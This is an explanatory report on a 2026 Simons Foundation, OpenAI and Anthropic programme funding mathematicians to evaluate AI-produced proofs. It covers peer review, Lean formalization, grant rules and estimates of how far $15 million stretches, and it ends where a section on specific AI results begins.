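# The $15 million programme by the Simons Foundation, Anthropic and OpenAI to help mathematicians deal with AI

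## Who are the funders, and how do mathematicians normally check new results?

On 15 October 2026 the Simons Foundation announced a $15 million programme with the AI companies OpenAI and Anthropic to help mathematicians deal with the rapid rise of AI in their field. The foundation is a private charity in New York that funds research in mathematics and basic science. The $15 million is a mix of money and resources. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Pledges $5 Million for Mathematicians Reviewing AI Research* (2026), the programme is meant to help mathematicians judge results reached with AI, discuss how to use them, and agree on standards for checking them. Mathematics has always depended on people reading proofs, but AI models can now write proofs of new theorems faster than mathematicians can read them.

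### The Simons Foundation

Jim and Marilyn Simons founded the Simons Foundation in 1994 with money from finance, but Jim Simons (1938–2024) had been a research mathematician before he went into finance. He earned his doctorate at Berkeley at 23 and worked as a code breaker for the US National Security Agency, but lost that job in 1968 over his public opposition to the Vietnam War. He then ran the mathematics department at Stony Brook University for ten years. In 1974 he and the geometer Shiing-Shen Chern published what are now called Chern–Simons invariants, measurements of curved spaces that physicists later used in quantum field theory and string theory. Neither man knew any physics at the time, according to the foundation's *Remembering the Life and Careers of Jim Simons* (2024).

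In 1978 Simons left academia and started the investment firm that became Renaissance Technologies. The firm used mathematical models to trade stocks, commodities and currencies, and preferred to hire mathematicians and physicists over people from Wall Street. *James Simons, mathematician, philanthropist and hedge fund founder, has died* (Associated Press, 2024) estimates that the couple built a fortune of more than $30 billion.

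The Simons Foundation is very rich by the standards of pure mathematics. It held $4.66 billion in assets at the end of 2025 and spent $249.7 million on its programmes that year, according to the unaudited accounts in its *Annual Report 2025 Edition* (2026). Mathematics gets only part of that money because the programmes also cover autism, neuroscience, biology and astrophysics, though the foundation calls mathematics its "intellectual core" in *Our History*, on its website.

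Much of the Simons Foundation's funding for mathematicians gives them time for research and chances to meet one another. The grants in its *2026 Simons Fellows in Mathematics Announced* (2026) extend a professor's research leave from one term to a full academic year. Other grants pay for travel by recent doctoral graduates or support doctoral students in their last years. The foundation's *2026 Targeted Grants to Institutes Announced* (2026) lists nine institutes, including Oberwolfach in Germany, where mathematicians meet for week-long workshops.

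The foundation also pays for things that much of the profession uses every day. It covers the cost of Magma, a program for algebraic computation, for all academic and non-profit researchers in the United States. It has funded arXiv, the website where mathematicians post new papers, since 2011. Ivan Oransky, who advises the foundation on scientific publishing, told the American Institute of Physics that this support will continue for at least five more years. The foundation has also funded Lean, the software that mathematicians most often use to check proofs by computer. A related charity, Simons Foundation International, gave $5 million to the non-profit that has developed Lean since 2023. Leonardo de Moura, Lean's creator, says the organisation could not run without philanthropic money.

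The foundation also owns *Quanta Magazine*, an online science magazine that it started in 2012 and that took its current name a year later. The magazine's staff won a Pulitzer Prize in 2022. On 11 September 2026 the foundation announced a weekly *Quanta* dispatch on AI in mathematics (*Quanta Magazine Launches Weekly Dispatch to Cover How AI Is Changing*, 2026). That same week AI had helped to prove one of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous questions for each of which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million. *Quanta* is editorially independent, but its ownership is relevant to anyone who follows the programme through its coverage.

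### OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI, founded in 2015, makes ChatGPT. Its competitor Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded in 2021, makes the Claude models. Both companies build large language models, programs that learn patterns from huge amounts of text and can write prose, computer code and, increasingly, mathematics.

Two episodes in 2026 show how quickly AI has improved at mathematics. Early in the year, someone aged only 23 solved Erdős Problem 1196, a 60-year-old question, with the help of ChatGPT and Lean. The work took just over 80 minutes of computing time. Then on 6 October, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model. It withdrew three the next day, and it sorts the remaining 719 into 372 result families, which are groups of manuscripts that share a problem or a method.

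Anthropic and OpenAI will give researchers supported by the Simons Foundation access to AI tools and compute. OpenAI is helping to pay for the assessment of a kind of work that it produces in bulk, and both companies will supply some of the tools used to assess it.

### From preprint to textbook

A proof establishes a theorem permanently if every step is correct. Checking the steps is slow, and journals do only part of it. The checking normally starts with an author who understands the argument.

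Richard Schwartz, a mathematician at Brown University, is a good example, partly because he first got his result wrong. A Möbius band is a strip of paper with a half twist and its short ends joined. The shorter the strip, the harder it is to twist, and Schwartz wanted to know how short it can be relative to its width. A folding pattern in papers from as early as 1930 makes a band from a strip whose length is √3 (about 1.73) times its width, but nobody could prove that a shorter strip was impossible. Schwartz wrote a computer model, cut the band along certain lines in the model, and assumed that this left a parallelogram. He used that assumption in a paper that improved the known bound, then spent three years trying to push the argument further. When he finally cut open a real paper band, he got a trapezoid. The error invalidated his improvement, but he redid the calculation with the right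 shape and within a few days proved that a shorter strip was impossible. He sent the new proof to other mathematicians interested in the problem and used their suggestions to tighten it.

An author like this is the first person to look for errors in the proof. The author can also explain a step's purpose to a colleague who gets stuck, and has the best chance of fixing the step if it is wrong. An AI-produced result, meaning a theorem whose proof a model found and wrote mainly by itself, may have no such author, in which case its readers have to be the first people to understand it.

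Next the author posts a preprint, a version of the paper that no journal has yet reviewed. In mathematics this nearly always means posting it on arXiv, which the physicist Paul Ginsparg started in 1991 and which became an independent non-profit in 2026 after many years at Cornell University. Volunteer moderators screen submissions, but arXiv does not peer review them, as the journalist Nicola Jones (2026) points out. Posting is free and gives the paper a public text and date, without guaranteeing that it is correct. Specialists skim the new listings and closely read the few papers they might want to build on.

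Meanwhile the author gives talks. A research seminar usually lasts about an hour and the audience can interrupt, so questions often reveal when a speaker cannot explain why a step works. Listeners also pick up the main idea of a proof much faster than they would by reading it. Institutes that host visiting researchers serve the same purpose on a larger scale, by bringing together people who work on related questions for a week or a term.

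The author also submits the paper to a journal. An editor picks one or more referees who know the area, and they report back months later, or sometimes years later for a very long paper. Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University, a former editor of the journal *Experimental Mathematics*, says that a journal separately evaluates whether the mathematics is correct and whether it is interesting. Referees seldom check every line for correctness. They test the steps that look risky and trust the earlier theorems that the paper cites, since no one can personally verify every result that new work needs. The Simons Foundation's annual report calls this the "trust bottleneck" and says that, as a result, mathematicians tend to rely on papers by people they know or in journals they trust.

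Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem shows what each stage of checking can catch. The theorem says that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Wiles announced his proof in lectures at Cambridge in June 1993, and the experts in the audience raised no objection. Over the following months Nicholas Katz, one of the referees, went through the manuscript line by line, and one of the many questions he sent Wiles exposed a serious gap. Repairing it required an understanding of the whole strategy, and took Wiles about a year with the help of his former student Richard Taylor. The journal published the proof in 1995.

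After publication, other mathematicians rework the proof. First proofs are often long and clumsy, and later ones can be much shorter. The prime number theorem says that the number of primes up to a large number N is roughly N divided by the natural logarithm of N. Jacques Hadamard and Charles-Jean de la Vallée Poussin each proved it in 1896, by difficult methods. In 1980 Donald Newman found a proof only a few pages long. Textbooks now contain versions that a graduate student can follow, and so many people have worked through the theorem that an undetected error is hard to imagine. This scrutiny is a far better test than a referee's report, but it can take decades, and most theorems never get it. Only a handful of people have read their proofs closely.

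Professors, postdoctoral researchers and doctoral students do nearly all of this work. Universities pay them to teach and do their own research. Referees are generally unpaid, many editors are paid little or nothing, and nobody commissions simpler proofs. The system relies on the expectation that mathematicians who want their papers read will also read other people's.

How well mathematicians can check new results therefore depends on the number of papers and on what universities reward. In October 2026, thirty-two mathematicians from academia, government and industry met at Harvard to discuss research in the age of AI. Their *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026), from Harvard's Center for Mathematical Sciences and Applications, calls for academic incentives to change as the relative merits of different kinds of scholarly work shift. It also acknowledges that many of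 the proposed changes may put a greater burden on faculty for a time. The Simons fellowships release some professors from teaching, but money cannot quickly produce more people who know a narrow subject well enough to judge a hard paper in it.

### Formal proof, Lean and Mathlib

Ordinary proofs leave out many steps that the reader has to fill in. "It is easy to see" may replace a page of algebra. A formal proof is written in a computer language, with enough detail for software to check every step. Mathematicians call rewriting a proof this way formalization. Roberts (2026), in *The NSF Mathematics Institutes*, describes it as translating axioms, definitions, lemmas (small auxiliary theorems) and theorems into machine-readable code.

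Lean is a language for writing such proofs and the program that checks them. De Moura released it in 2013, after seeing that a debugging program he had written could do much more. Coq, Isabelle and Mizar can also check proofs, but none has attracted as many mathematicians. Much of Lean's reputation dates from 2021, when its users confirmed a complicated new proof by Peter Scholze, who had asked for the check. Scholze is a winner of the Fields Medal, one of the highest awards in mathematics.

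As a small example of what the software does, here is a formal proof that the sum of two even numbers is even. Lean ignores the text after each double dash, which is a comment for human readers.

```
theorem sum_of_two_evens (m n : ℕ)
    (hm : Even m) (hn : Even n) : Even (m + n) := by
  obtain ⟨a, ha⟩ := hm        -- m = a + a
  obtain ⟨b, hb⟩ := hn        -- n = b + b
  exact ⟨a + b, by omega⟩     -- m + n = (a + b) + (a + b)
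```

The first two lines state the theorem that if m and n are even natural numbers, then m + n is even. "Even" here means that the number equals some natural number added to itself. The next two lines use that definition to get numbers a and b with m = a + a and n = b + b. The last line gives a + b as the number that, added to itself, equals m + n. The word "omega" calls an automatic procedure for simple arithmetic, which has to supply a proof of that equation. Lean's core program then checks the whole proof against a small set of logical rules. If someone mistakenly writes a + b + 1 in the last line, Lean rejects the proof.

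Lean checks the theorem exactly as someone typed it, so people still have to judge whether the typed version matches what they meant and whether the theorem was worth proving. Kontorovich's example is that Lean will certify 17 + 18 = 35, which is correct but of no interest to a journal.

The word "Even" in the example comes from Mathlib, Lean's shared library. Somebody wrote the definition once, and everyone who uses the library gets the same one. Mathlib also contains this theorem, under the name Even.add, so a mathematician would normally just cite it. Large proofs rely on the library in the same way, and the more it contains, the less each new project has to build.

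Coding proofs in Lean takes a lot of labour. In June 2025 the Simons Foundation brought 57 graduate students, postdocs and other early-career researchers to its New York headquarters for a two-week Lean workshop, which Kontorovich led with Antoine Chambert-Loir and Heather MacBeth. One of their targets was the prime number theorem. The project already had a blueprint, a map of every statement in the proof and how they depend on one another, and volunteers had been filling in the pieces at weekends. The workshop participants finished the rest in five eight-hour days. It took this much work even though mathematicians had understood the theorem thoroughly for more than a century. The lasting gain was the lemmas and definitions the participants coded, which later projects can reuse.

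New research often involves areas of mathematics that the library barely covers. In October 2025 two American institutes held a week-long workshop on writing the theory of partial differential equations, which describe heat and fluid flow, in Lean. Few people have the expertise in both Lean and the relevant mathematics that formalization at this level needs. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, a number theorist and long-time Lean user, told Roberts that he could write such code together with a specialist in the equations, but that neither could have done it alone.

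Mathlib has also grown largely through volunteers, but relying on them is becoming harder. Renaissance Philanthropy, a non-profit that houses a project to expand the library, calls Mathlib the world's largest collection of computer-verified mathematics. The non-profit is now hiring professionals to review additions. Alex Gerko, founder of the trading firm XTX Markets, gave $10 million in 2025 towards this work and a new interface for Lean.

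## What did the three funders promise in October 2026?

The Simons Foundation announced the programme on 15 October under the title *Simons Foundation Launches $15M Effort To Help Mathematicians Navigate AI Era*. It called the programme "a new set of initiatives" to help mathematicians with "the rapid rise of artificial intelligence in the field".

OpenAI had made part of this promise nine days earlier in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the post that accompanied its 722 manuscripts. The company said it would fund workshops, conferences and special programmes on understanding major results produced by AI, and would give details soon. By 15 October, Anthropic was also backing the plan and the Simons Foundation was in charge of the awards.

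### Aims and activities

The programme aims to help mathematicians evaluate recent AI-assisted results, learn new tools, exchange views on AI, and develop shared standards. "AI-assisted" covers both AI-produced results, like those in OpenAI's manuscripts, and a theorem whose author only asked a model to look for a useful lemma.

Evaluation here seems to include checking, understanding and extending what AI has produced. The fullest account in Chinese, *1500万美元！OpenAI联手Anthropic，请数学家给AI“验卷”* (2026) from the news site 凤凰网 (Phoenix), reports that the three funders want to help mathematicians do all three, and its title compares the work to marking AI's exam papers. The Swedish journalist Stenlund (2026), in *OpenAI försöker blidka arga matematiker*, also describes OpenAI's money as help with both examining results and developing them further. These are different jobs, because a mathematician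 could confirm every line of a proof without seeing why it works, and then be unable to use its method on another problem.

David Spergel, the foundation's president, explained the wider aim by saying that people should not see mathematics only as a collection of proofs and theorems, because it is also a shared understanding driven by human curiosity, 凤凰网 reported. On that view, a correct proof that nobody understands is unfinished, and it makes sense to pay people to study it.

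Accounts of the fourth aim differ slightly. EconoTimes describes standards for reviewing AI-assisted results, whereas 凤凰网 describes discussions of how mathematicians should use the tools and by what standards. Reviewing standards might cover when a journal should ask for a formal proof, while standards for use might cover what authors must disclose about the help they got from a model. The programme could support work on both, but journal editors would have to adopt the reviewing standards and individual mathematicians the standards for use.

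The funders were less specific about activities. EconoTimes reported that the foundation will pay for workshops, conferences and "other activities". Workshops suit the second and third aims well, since people can learn a tool or argue about its use in a week, but they suit evaluation less well. The referee who found the gap in Wiles's proof had spent months on the manuscript, and a long AI-produced proof could need as much time from someone equally expert. The programme could help more with this if "other activities" covered individual researchers' time. For example, it would help a great deal to pay for a term's release from teaching or to hire a postdoctoral researcher to work through one proof.

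The Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI), nine unpaid mathematicians and physicists who advise AI companies, had already said in late September that the companies should publish their results and also pay for people to understand them. According to 凤凰网, the group proposed summer schools on complicated proofs and long-term research groups, which would have time to take a long argument apart and explain it to others.

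OpenAI tried something similar soon after the announcement. On 26 October, OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* called the company's latest manuscripts a form of "raw research data". OpenAI had asked outside experts to act as "shepherds" and organise groups to understand the results. This skilled work takes people away from their own research, so it is a natural use for the programme's money.

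### Who manages the money

The Simons Foundation manages the awards, and researchers submit proposals to it. Four days after the announcement, it invited applications for one set of grants, *Targeted Grants to Math+AI Institutes* (2026), with a deadline of noon on 1 December.

Under this arrangement, the people who judge the companies' work get their grants from a charity. A mathematician who finds a serious error in an OpenAI manuscript will have a grant from the foundation and will not have to ask OpenAI for the next one. According to 凤凰网, Spergel also insisted that the mathematical community lead the discussions the programme pays for. The arrangement only partly protects mathematicians from the companies' influence, because two of the three funders are AI companies and the foundation may want them to contribute again.

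EconoTimes reports that the companies' tools and compute may also go to teams in basic science, and 凤凰网 reports that they will serve fields outside mathematics. The astrophysicists, biologists and neuroscientists whom the foundation funds can use far more computing time than most mathematicians. If the $15 million includes the value of these scientists' computing time, mathematicians will receive less than the full amount.

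### How the $15 million divides

OpenAI's share is the best documented. The company pledged $5 million, and Euronews' *After AI maths backlash, OpenAI pledges $5m to math foundation* (2026) presented the pledge as a reaction to criticism. Stenlund calls the $5 million a donation to the foundation, worth about 50 million Swedish kronor. 凤凰网 also describes it as money, and says OpenAI will provide its models and compute in addition.

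There is much less evidence for Anthropic's share. On 16 October, the day after the announcement, EconoTimes reported that the funders had given no separate amounts for Anthropic or the foundation. On 10 November, 凤凰网 reported that Anthropic had committed $5 million in money, compute and access to its Claude models. The article listed an Anthropic post on X among its references. It also reported that Anthropic acknowledged that using AI well in mathematics, and in science more broadly, takes time, effort and resources.

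The $5 million figure for Anthropic comes from a single news report. It is plausible, since it matches OpenAI's share and leaves an equal third for the Simons Foundation. Anthropic's *AI for Science expands to foundations and research institutions* (2026), published on 28 October, highlights 20 partners in the company's AI for Science scheme, which has given researchers free Claude credits since May 2025. The article's introduction gives no dollar value for this wider support.

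The Simons Foundation's share is only inferred. If OpenAI and Anthropic are each giving $5 million, $5 million of the $15 million remains.

| Funder | Amount | Form | Basis for the amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $5 million | Money, with models and compute in addition | EconoTimes, Stenlund and 凤凰网 |
| Anthropic | $5 million | A mix of money, compute and access to Claude | 凤凰网 |
| Simons Foundation | Up to $5 million | Unknown | What remains of the $15 million |

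The table gives "up to" $5 million for the foundation because OpenAI is also providing models and compute, and the $15 million total covers both money and resources. If OpenAI's computing time is worth, say, $2 million and the funders counted it in the total, the foundation's share would be $3 million. If they left it out, the foundation's share would be $5 million and the whole package would be worth more than $15 million.

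The same uncertainty affects the amount of cash. If OpenAI and the foundation each give $5 million entirely in cash, the cash total would be between $10 million and $15 million, because Anthropic's contribution is only partly cash. If the programme's total includes $2 million of OpenAI's computing time, the range would be $8 million to $13 million. Both ranges could be too high, because the foundation might count staff time or the use of its New York building towards its share.

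### Why it matters how much is cash

Recipients can spend cash on anything the grant allows. Usage credits are prepaid access to a company's AI models, and recipients can use them only for that. Compute, which is processing time on the computers that run the models, is almost as restricted. Funders call credits and compute in-kind support because the giver provides a product or service instead of money.

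In-kind support usually costs the giver less than its stated value. If a company spent $40 on electricity and worn-out chips to provide model use that it sells for $100, credits with a list price of $1 million would cost it $400,000, or less if researchers left some unused. These numbers are invented, and the real gap could be much smaller. When a company's computers are already full, it gives up sales to provide the credits, so the gift costs it nearly the full price. Credits also introduce researchers to the company's products, which may bring in paying customers later.

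Credits are worth their full price to a recipient only if they replace something the recipient would have bought anyway. They cannot pay for travel or lodging, so the organisers of a one-week workshop for 30 people would need $60,000 in cash, assuming $2,000 per person. Doctoral students' stipends, postdocs' salaries and replacement lecturers for professors on leave also have to be paid for in cash.

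Young mathematicians have the most to gain from cash. The thirty-two mathematicians who met at Harvard a week after the announcement asked universities and funding agencies to prioritise training and funding for students and early-career researchers. In the same recommendations, Harvard CMSA called for partnerships with industry that put people first, "particularly trainees". A free subscription helps a trainee learn a tool, but a trainee who spends a year on someone else's proof also needs money to live on.

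Many researchers could also get free or cheap access without the programme. In July 2026, OpenAI offered 100,000 scientists, mathematicians and engineers free access to its most advanced models (*Accelerating scientific discovery with ChatGPT for Academic Researchers*, 2026). By 10 August it had received more than 13,000 applications, representing up to 65,000 researchers, and planned to choose the first 10,000 by lottery. On 16 November it widened the offer to 200,000 researchers, according to OpenAI's news page *Science*.

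Anthropic made a similar offer in August, opening 10,000 places for scientists for one year, according to its *Expanding our support for scientists* (2026). Standard subscriptions were free, and premium ones, with five times the usage limit, cost $15 a month. At that price, premium access for 1,000 mathematicians would cost $180,000 a year. The programme therefore couldn't sensibly use several million dollars' worth of ordinary subscriptions unless it valued them at a much higher price.

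In-kind support is more useful to people whose work needs more than an ordinary subscription provides. A team that wants to turn a long proof into Lean code might run many copies of a model for days, and few mathematics departments have a budget for that. Anthropic had already begun to look for projects of this size. In August it said it would offer credits to fields beyond biology, including for research that needs a lot of compute. It gave as an example its models' progress on the Riemann zeta function, which is central to the study of prime numbers.

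Even so, mathematicians probably need more of specialists' time than they need computing time. OpenAI estimated that its average result of 6 October took the equivalent of roughly three hours of ChatGPT Pro, the company's premium service. A specialist may need weeks or months to understand such a result. More compute can shorten some of that work, for instance by having a model explain a step or draft a formal proof, but it can also produce more manuscripts for the same specialists to read. The argument for providing a large share of the money as cash is that it pays for the specialists' time.

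### Which models, for how long, and on whose terms

The accounts in EconoTimes and 凤凰网 do not specify which OpenAI models grantees will get. This matters because an unreleased model wrote the 722 manuscripts, and a mathematician stuck on one of its proofs might want to ask that model what a step is for, or test whether it can find a simpler proof. On 6 October OpenAI said it was working to release the model responsibly, but gave no date. It also published ten summaries of the model's reasoning, which can help readers of those proofs, though readers cannot put questions to them.

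Neither account gives the programme's duration. Spread over five years, $15 million is $3 million a year. Spent in one year, it could pay for workshops while the October manuscripts are still new, but might leave nothing for later results. Duration also affects who can be hired, because a postdoctoral post normally lasts two or three years and a university will not advertise one with only a year's funding. When free credits run out, a group that has built its working methods around a tool has to pay for it or change its methods.

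EconoTimes also does not say who will choose the grantees, or whether the companies will have a vote or see the proposals. Any applicants who wanted to look for errors in OpenAI's manuscripts, or to compare its models with Anthropic's, would have good reason to ask whether staff at either company could read their plans in advance. The foundation could answer this by publishing the names of the reviewers and any role the companies have.

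Conditions on the use of the models may matter just as much to researchers. Grantees will need to know whether they can spend their grants on other companies' models and whether they can publish unfavourable findings without permission. They will also want to know what happens to the text they type in. A mathematician who asks a model about an unfinished proof is sending an unpublished idea to a company that does its own mathematical research. Unless the terms forbid it, the company might store the idea or use it to train a later model.

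## How is the money awarded, and how far does $15 million go?

The Simons Foundation's call of 19 October 2026 for Targeted Grants to Math+AI Institutes closed at noon New York time on 1 December. The grants go to institutes, so an individual mathematician would benefit by visiting one, taking a job at one or attending its events.

The $15 million probably pays for these grants, but the evidence is circumstantial. The foundation opened the call within days of the announcement, the subject is the same, and the foundation was already responsible for managing the programme's awards. It also has experience of running calls with another body's money, as Simons Foundation International, the related charity that supports Lean, is paying for the 2026 round of an older grant scheme for institutes that the Simons Foundation administers. However, the foundation's one-sentence summary of the new call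 mentions neither the AI companies nor the programme, and the foundation could have planned the call before October as an offshoot of the older scheme.

If the programme pays for the grants, this call was the first chance to apply for a share of the $15 million. If the foundation pays for them from its ordinary budget, the grants are on top of the $15 million, but mathematicians probably still had no way to apply to the programme itself in early December.

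### The foundation's ordinary grants to institutes

The summary of the Math+AI call gives a deadline but no amounts. The best guide to what the grants might look like is the older scheme, because the same division of the foundation runs both and their titles are nearly identical. Under the older scheme, described in the Simons Foundation's *Targeted Grants to Institutes*, an institute can ask for up to $750,000 over three years, or about $250,000 a year. The foundation expects to make up to ten awards a year. It does not renew them, but an institute can compete for a new grant when the old one ends.

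The $750,000 includes indirect costs of 20 percent, a contribution to overheads such as buildings and accounting. If the foundation calculates the 20 percent on the rest of the budget, an institute that gets the maximum has $625,000 for its activities and $125,000 for overheads.

If the Math+AI grants are also $750,000 each, ten of them would cost $7.5 million, half the programme's stated value. They would use up most of the cash if a large part of the $15 million comes as computing time and access to models.

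Institutes can use an ordinary grant to pay salaries to visiting scholars, postdoctoral researchers and graduate students, cover visitors' travel and lodging, and hold conferences, workshops and summer schools. They can also pay administrative staff, but not a summer salary for the professor who runs the grant. The researchers' salaries matter most for evaluation, because they could pay for longer study of a proof than a workshop allows.

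The 2026 awards show the range of things that institutes ask for:

- Oberwolfach in Germany brings 40 visiting professors a year from outside Europe, who attend a workshop there and also visit a European university.
- The Pacific Institute for the Mathematical Sciences in Canada pays for postdocs, a summer research programme and travel.
- A cosmology centre at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh is starting a programme for visiting postdocs who develop AI methods for astronomy.

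The Oberwolfach model would be easy to apply to AI-produced proofs. A specialist could spend a week there going through a proof with others, and then a month at a university teaching the method to people who might use it.

### Who could apply

Public and non-profit institutes in any country except China can apply to the ordinary scheme if they are already established and have physical premises. The foundation will not pay the main costs of setting up or running an institute. It also excludes centres that mainly support research by one university's own professors, because it wants the money to strengthen contacts between mathematicians in different places.

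The word "established" could cause difficulty in a field this new. Roberts describes the two hosts of the October 2025 Lean workshop on partial differential equations. One, the Simons Laufer Mathematical Sciences Institute in Berkeley, dates from 1982 and would easily meet the rule. The other, the Institute for Computer-Aided Reasoning in Mathematics at Carnegie Mellon, had opened only the month before. It is much closer to what "Math+AI" suggests, so the foundation would have good reason to relax the rule for the new call. But the foundation might instead use "Math+AI" for any mathematics institute that plans to work on AI, which would give older institutes an advantage.

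The requirement for a physical home has a bigger effect on who can do the checking. Many people who write formal proofs collaborate online from different countries. Under the ordinary rules, a group of Lean users who wanted to check one of OpenAI's proofs could not apply on their own and would have to find an institute willing to apply and host them. The programme also excludes China, including subcontracts and consultants living there, which rules out many mathematicians who could help with the reading.

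### From application to first payment

In the ordinary scheme, the institute's director usually applies. The application includes a three-year budget, a list of the institute's other sources of money, and a proposal of up to six pages, plus references and figures. Applicants must also state whether and how they used generative AI to write the proposal. The institution's designated signing official, who cannot be the applicant, then signs and submits the application.

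The foundation's scientific staff review the proposals with the division's scientific advisory board and a committee of outside experts. If the Math+AI call follows the same procedure, OpenAI and Anthropic will have no automatic vote on who gets the money, although an outside expert could have ties to one of them. The foundation's employees, including researchers at its Flatiron Institute, cannot lead an application or receive money from a grant. The foundation wrote these rules for a scheme that did not involve AI companies, and they place no such restriction on those companies' employees. The foundation would need to add one to keep them out of paid roles.

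Applications for the ordinary grants closed on 30 September 2026, and the grants start between 1 June and 1 September 2027, eight to eleven months later. The same interval would put the start of the Math+AI grants between August and November 2027. Decisions should come some months earlier, since the foundation announced its 2026 institute grants on 10 April. An institute that hears in spring can still organise an autumn workshop, but it will have missed the main hiring season for postdocs, who mostly apply in autumn for jobs that start a year later. Some of the people hired to study the October 2026 manuscripts might therefore not start until autumn 2028.

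Between the programme's announcement and 17 November, the news list on the Simons Foundation's website included no award or workshop under the programme and no second call for work on AI in mathematics. The list is incomplete, because it omits the Math+AI call. But that call is unlikely to have produced any grants yet in early December, only days after applications closed.

Research grants normally start slowly, and reviewers need time to choose well. But on 6 October OpenAI promised workshops on its major results, with details to follow soon, and a slow start doesn't suit those. Small grants with quick decisions would suit them better, and the foundation could offer these alongside the larger ones.

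### Other money for AI and mathematics

The programme is one of several recent funds for AI in mathematics and science, some of which are larger. The closest comparison is Renaissance Philanthropy's *AI for Math Fund*, whose founding donor is Alex Gerko's trading firm, XTX Markets. It launched with $9.2 million, gave $18 million to its first 29 projects and has since added $13 million. The two later sums total $31 million, about twice the programme's $15 million. The fund nearly doubled between its launch and its first awards, so the programme could also grow if its first grants go well.

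The fund mainly supports people who apply AI to mathematics or build tools for mathematicians, whereas the programme also pays for work to understand what AI has already produced. Both support workshops, which the fund can cover with seed grants of up to $100,000. Individuals and teams anywhere in the world can apply to the fund, so a mathematician without an institute's backing would have a better chance there than in a call for institutes. The fund's 2026 grants range from $100,000 to $1 million and last 12 to 24 months.

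Gerko's separate gift of $10 million is for Mathlib and a new Lean interface, a much narrower purpose than the programme's. If the three funders spent as much on formal proof, they would have only $5 million left for everything else.

The foundation has other AI grants. In September it invited proposals to use Empire AI, a computing centre that research institutions in New York State share. The Simons Foundation's *Funding Opportunity Available for Empire AI Projects* (2026) offers $6 million in total for two-year research programmes, and the foundation has also given $75 million to the consortium behind the centre. The Simons Foundation's *Utilizing the Full Power of Empire AI Request for Applications* lists plans to fund six to 12 proposals. Each award is either $500,000 or $1 million, according to the University at Albany's *Simons Foundation*, a notice to the university's researchers.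 The eligible fields include mathematics, astrophysics, biology, neuroscience and physical chemistry, so mathematicians may get only one or two of the awards. The deadline was also noon on 1 December.

A much larger effort followed in November. The Simons Foundation's *New $70M Philanthropic Effort Creates 120 Research Positions Across New York* (2026) describes more than 120 jobs for early-career researchers who use AI in science. That is at most about $580,000 per job, and at that rate $15 million would pay for roughly 25 jobs. The comparison is rough because the $70 million may cover more than salaries.

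$15 million would not go far towards creating new institutes, though the word "institutes" in the title of the Math+AI call might suggest that the Simons Foundation means to do so. In 2023 the foundation joined the US National Science Foundation (NSF) in running a competition for up to two new AI institutes in astronomy. Each funder committed $20 million over five years, according to the Simons Foundation's *NSF-Simons National Artificial Intelligence (AI) Research Institutes in the Astronomical Sciences*. One such institute costs about $4 million a year, so $15 million would run it for less than four years.

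| Source of money | Total | Recipients | Amount per recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| The programme | $15 million, partly in kind | None announced by 17 November 2026 | Unknown |
| Ordinary grants to institutes | Up to $7.5 million a year | Up to ten institutes a year | Up to $750,000 over three years |
| AI for Math Fund, first awards | $18 million | 29 projects | About $620,000 on average |
| Gerko's gift | $10 million | Mathlib and a Lean interface | Not applicable |
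| Empire AI call | $6 million | Six to 12 research programmes | $500,000 or $1 million over two years |
| New York research jobs | $70 million | More than 120 jobs | At most about $580,000 |
| NSF–Simons astronomy institutes | $40 million | Up to two institutes | About $20 million over five years |

The $15 million is a large sum for mathematics but a modest one for the funders. It equals two years of the Simons Foundation's ordinary grants to institutes, and most of it can be spent on people because mathematicians need little equipment. Even if the foundation's share is the full $5 million, that is about 2 percent of what it spent on its programmes in 2025.

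### What the money could do for one release

If the $15 million were divided equally among the 372 result families in OpenAI's October release, each would get about $40,000. That would pay for a one-week workshop for 20 people on one family, at the $2,000 per person assumed earlier, or for six months of a postdoc's time, assuming salary and benefits cost $80,000 a year.

Either would be a serious attempt to understand a result. Twenty specialists meeting for a week could probably find out whether a proof of moderate length has a gap, and could explain its main idea to one another. A postdoc with six months could go through the proof line by line, write a readable version and perhaps simplify it. A very long proof in an unfamiliar area would take more work.

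The true figure is lower because part of the $15 million is in kind and institutes would keep some of each grant for overheads. The programme's other three aims could also easily take as much money as evaluation does. Harvard CMSA's summit report calls for connected repositories of mathematical results, for subject experts to guide reusable formal libraries, and for shared resources for large collaborations, all of which might compete for the money.

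The table below shows these deductions one at a time, assuming that $10 million of the total is cash, that half the cash goes on evaluation, and that overheads add 20 percent to the cost of each activity. The first two assumptions are guesses.

| Money counted | Total | Per result family |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | $15 million | $40,300 |
| Cash only | $10 million | $26,900 |
| Half the cash, for evaluation | $5 million | $13,400 |
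| The same, after overheads | $4.2 million | $11,200 |

A grant of $11,200 could pay for five people to meet for a week, or for a postdoc to work for about seven weeks. That might be enough to check a short proof or decide whether a longer one deserves more attention, but it would rarely be enough to understand a hard proof and turn its method into something other mathematicians can use.

The in-kind support would make up some of the difference, but a team would still have to check that a model's explanation of a step is right.

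Nobody would divide the money equally among the 372 families, because some contain results that many mathematicians want to use and others will interest very few. If the foundation instead spent all $10 million in cash on evaluation, it could make 13 grants of $750,000. After overheads, each institute would have about $208,000 a year, enough for one postdoc and three 20-person workshops. Over three years, the 13 institutes would hold 117 workshops and employ postdocs for a total of 39 years.

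That is roughly one workshop for every three of the 372 families. If the money went only to the 30 most important, each would get nearly four workshops and more than a year of a postdoc's time, which is close to the attention a major human proof receives. On these assumptions, the programme could pay for a thorough study of a few dozen results from one release, but would have nothing left for training, standards or the results OpenAI has published since. Specialists in many areas would also need to read at least part of the other 342 before mathematicians could choose the 30 with any confidence.

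## Which AI results were mathematicians being asked to absorb?

OpenAI's release of 722 manuscripts on 6 October was the largest in a series that began in May 2026 with one disproof in geometry. Ten results followed in August, and the solution to a Millennium Prize Problem followed in September. Anthropic and smaller companies were also producing mathematics in those months, so specialists already had plenty of AI work to read by October.

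### May: the unit distance problem

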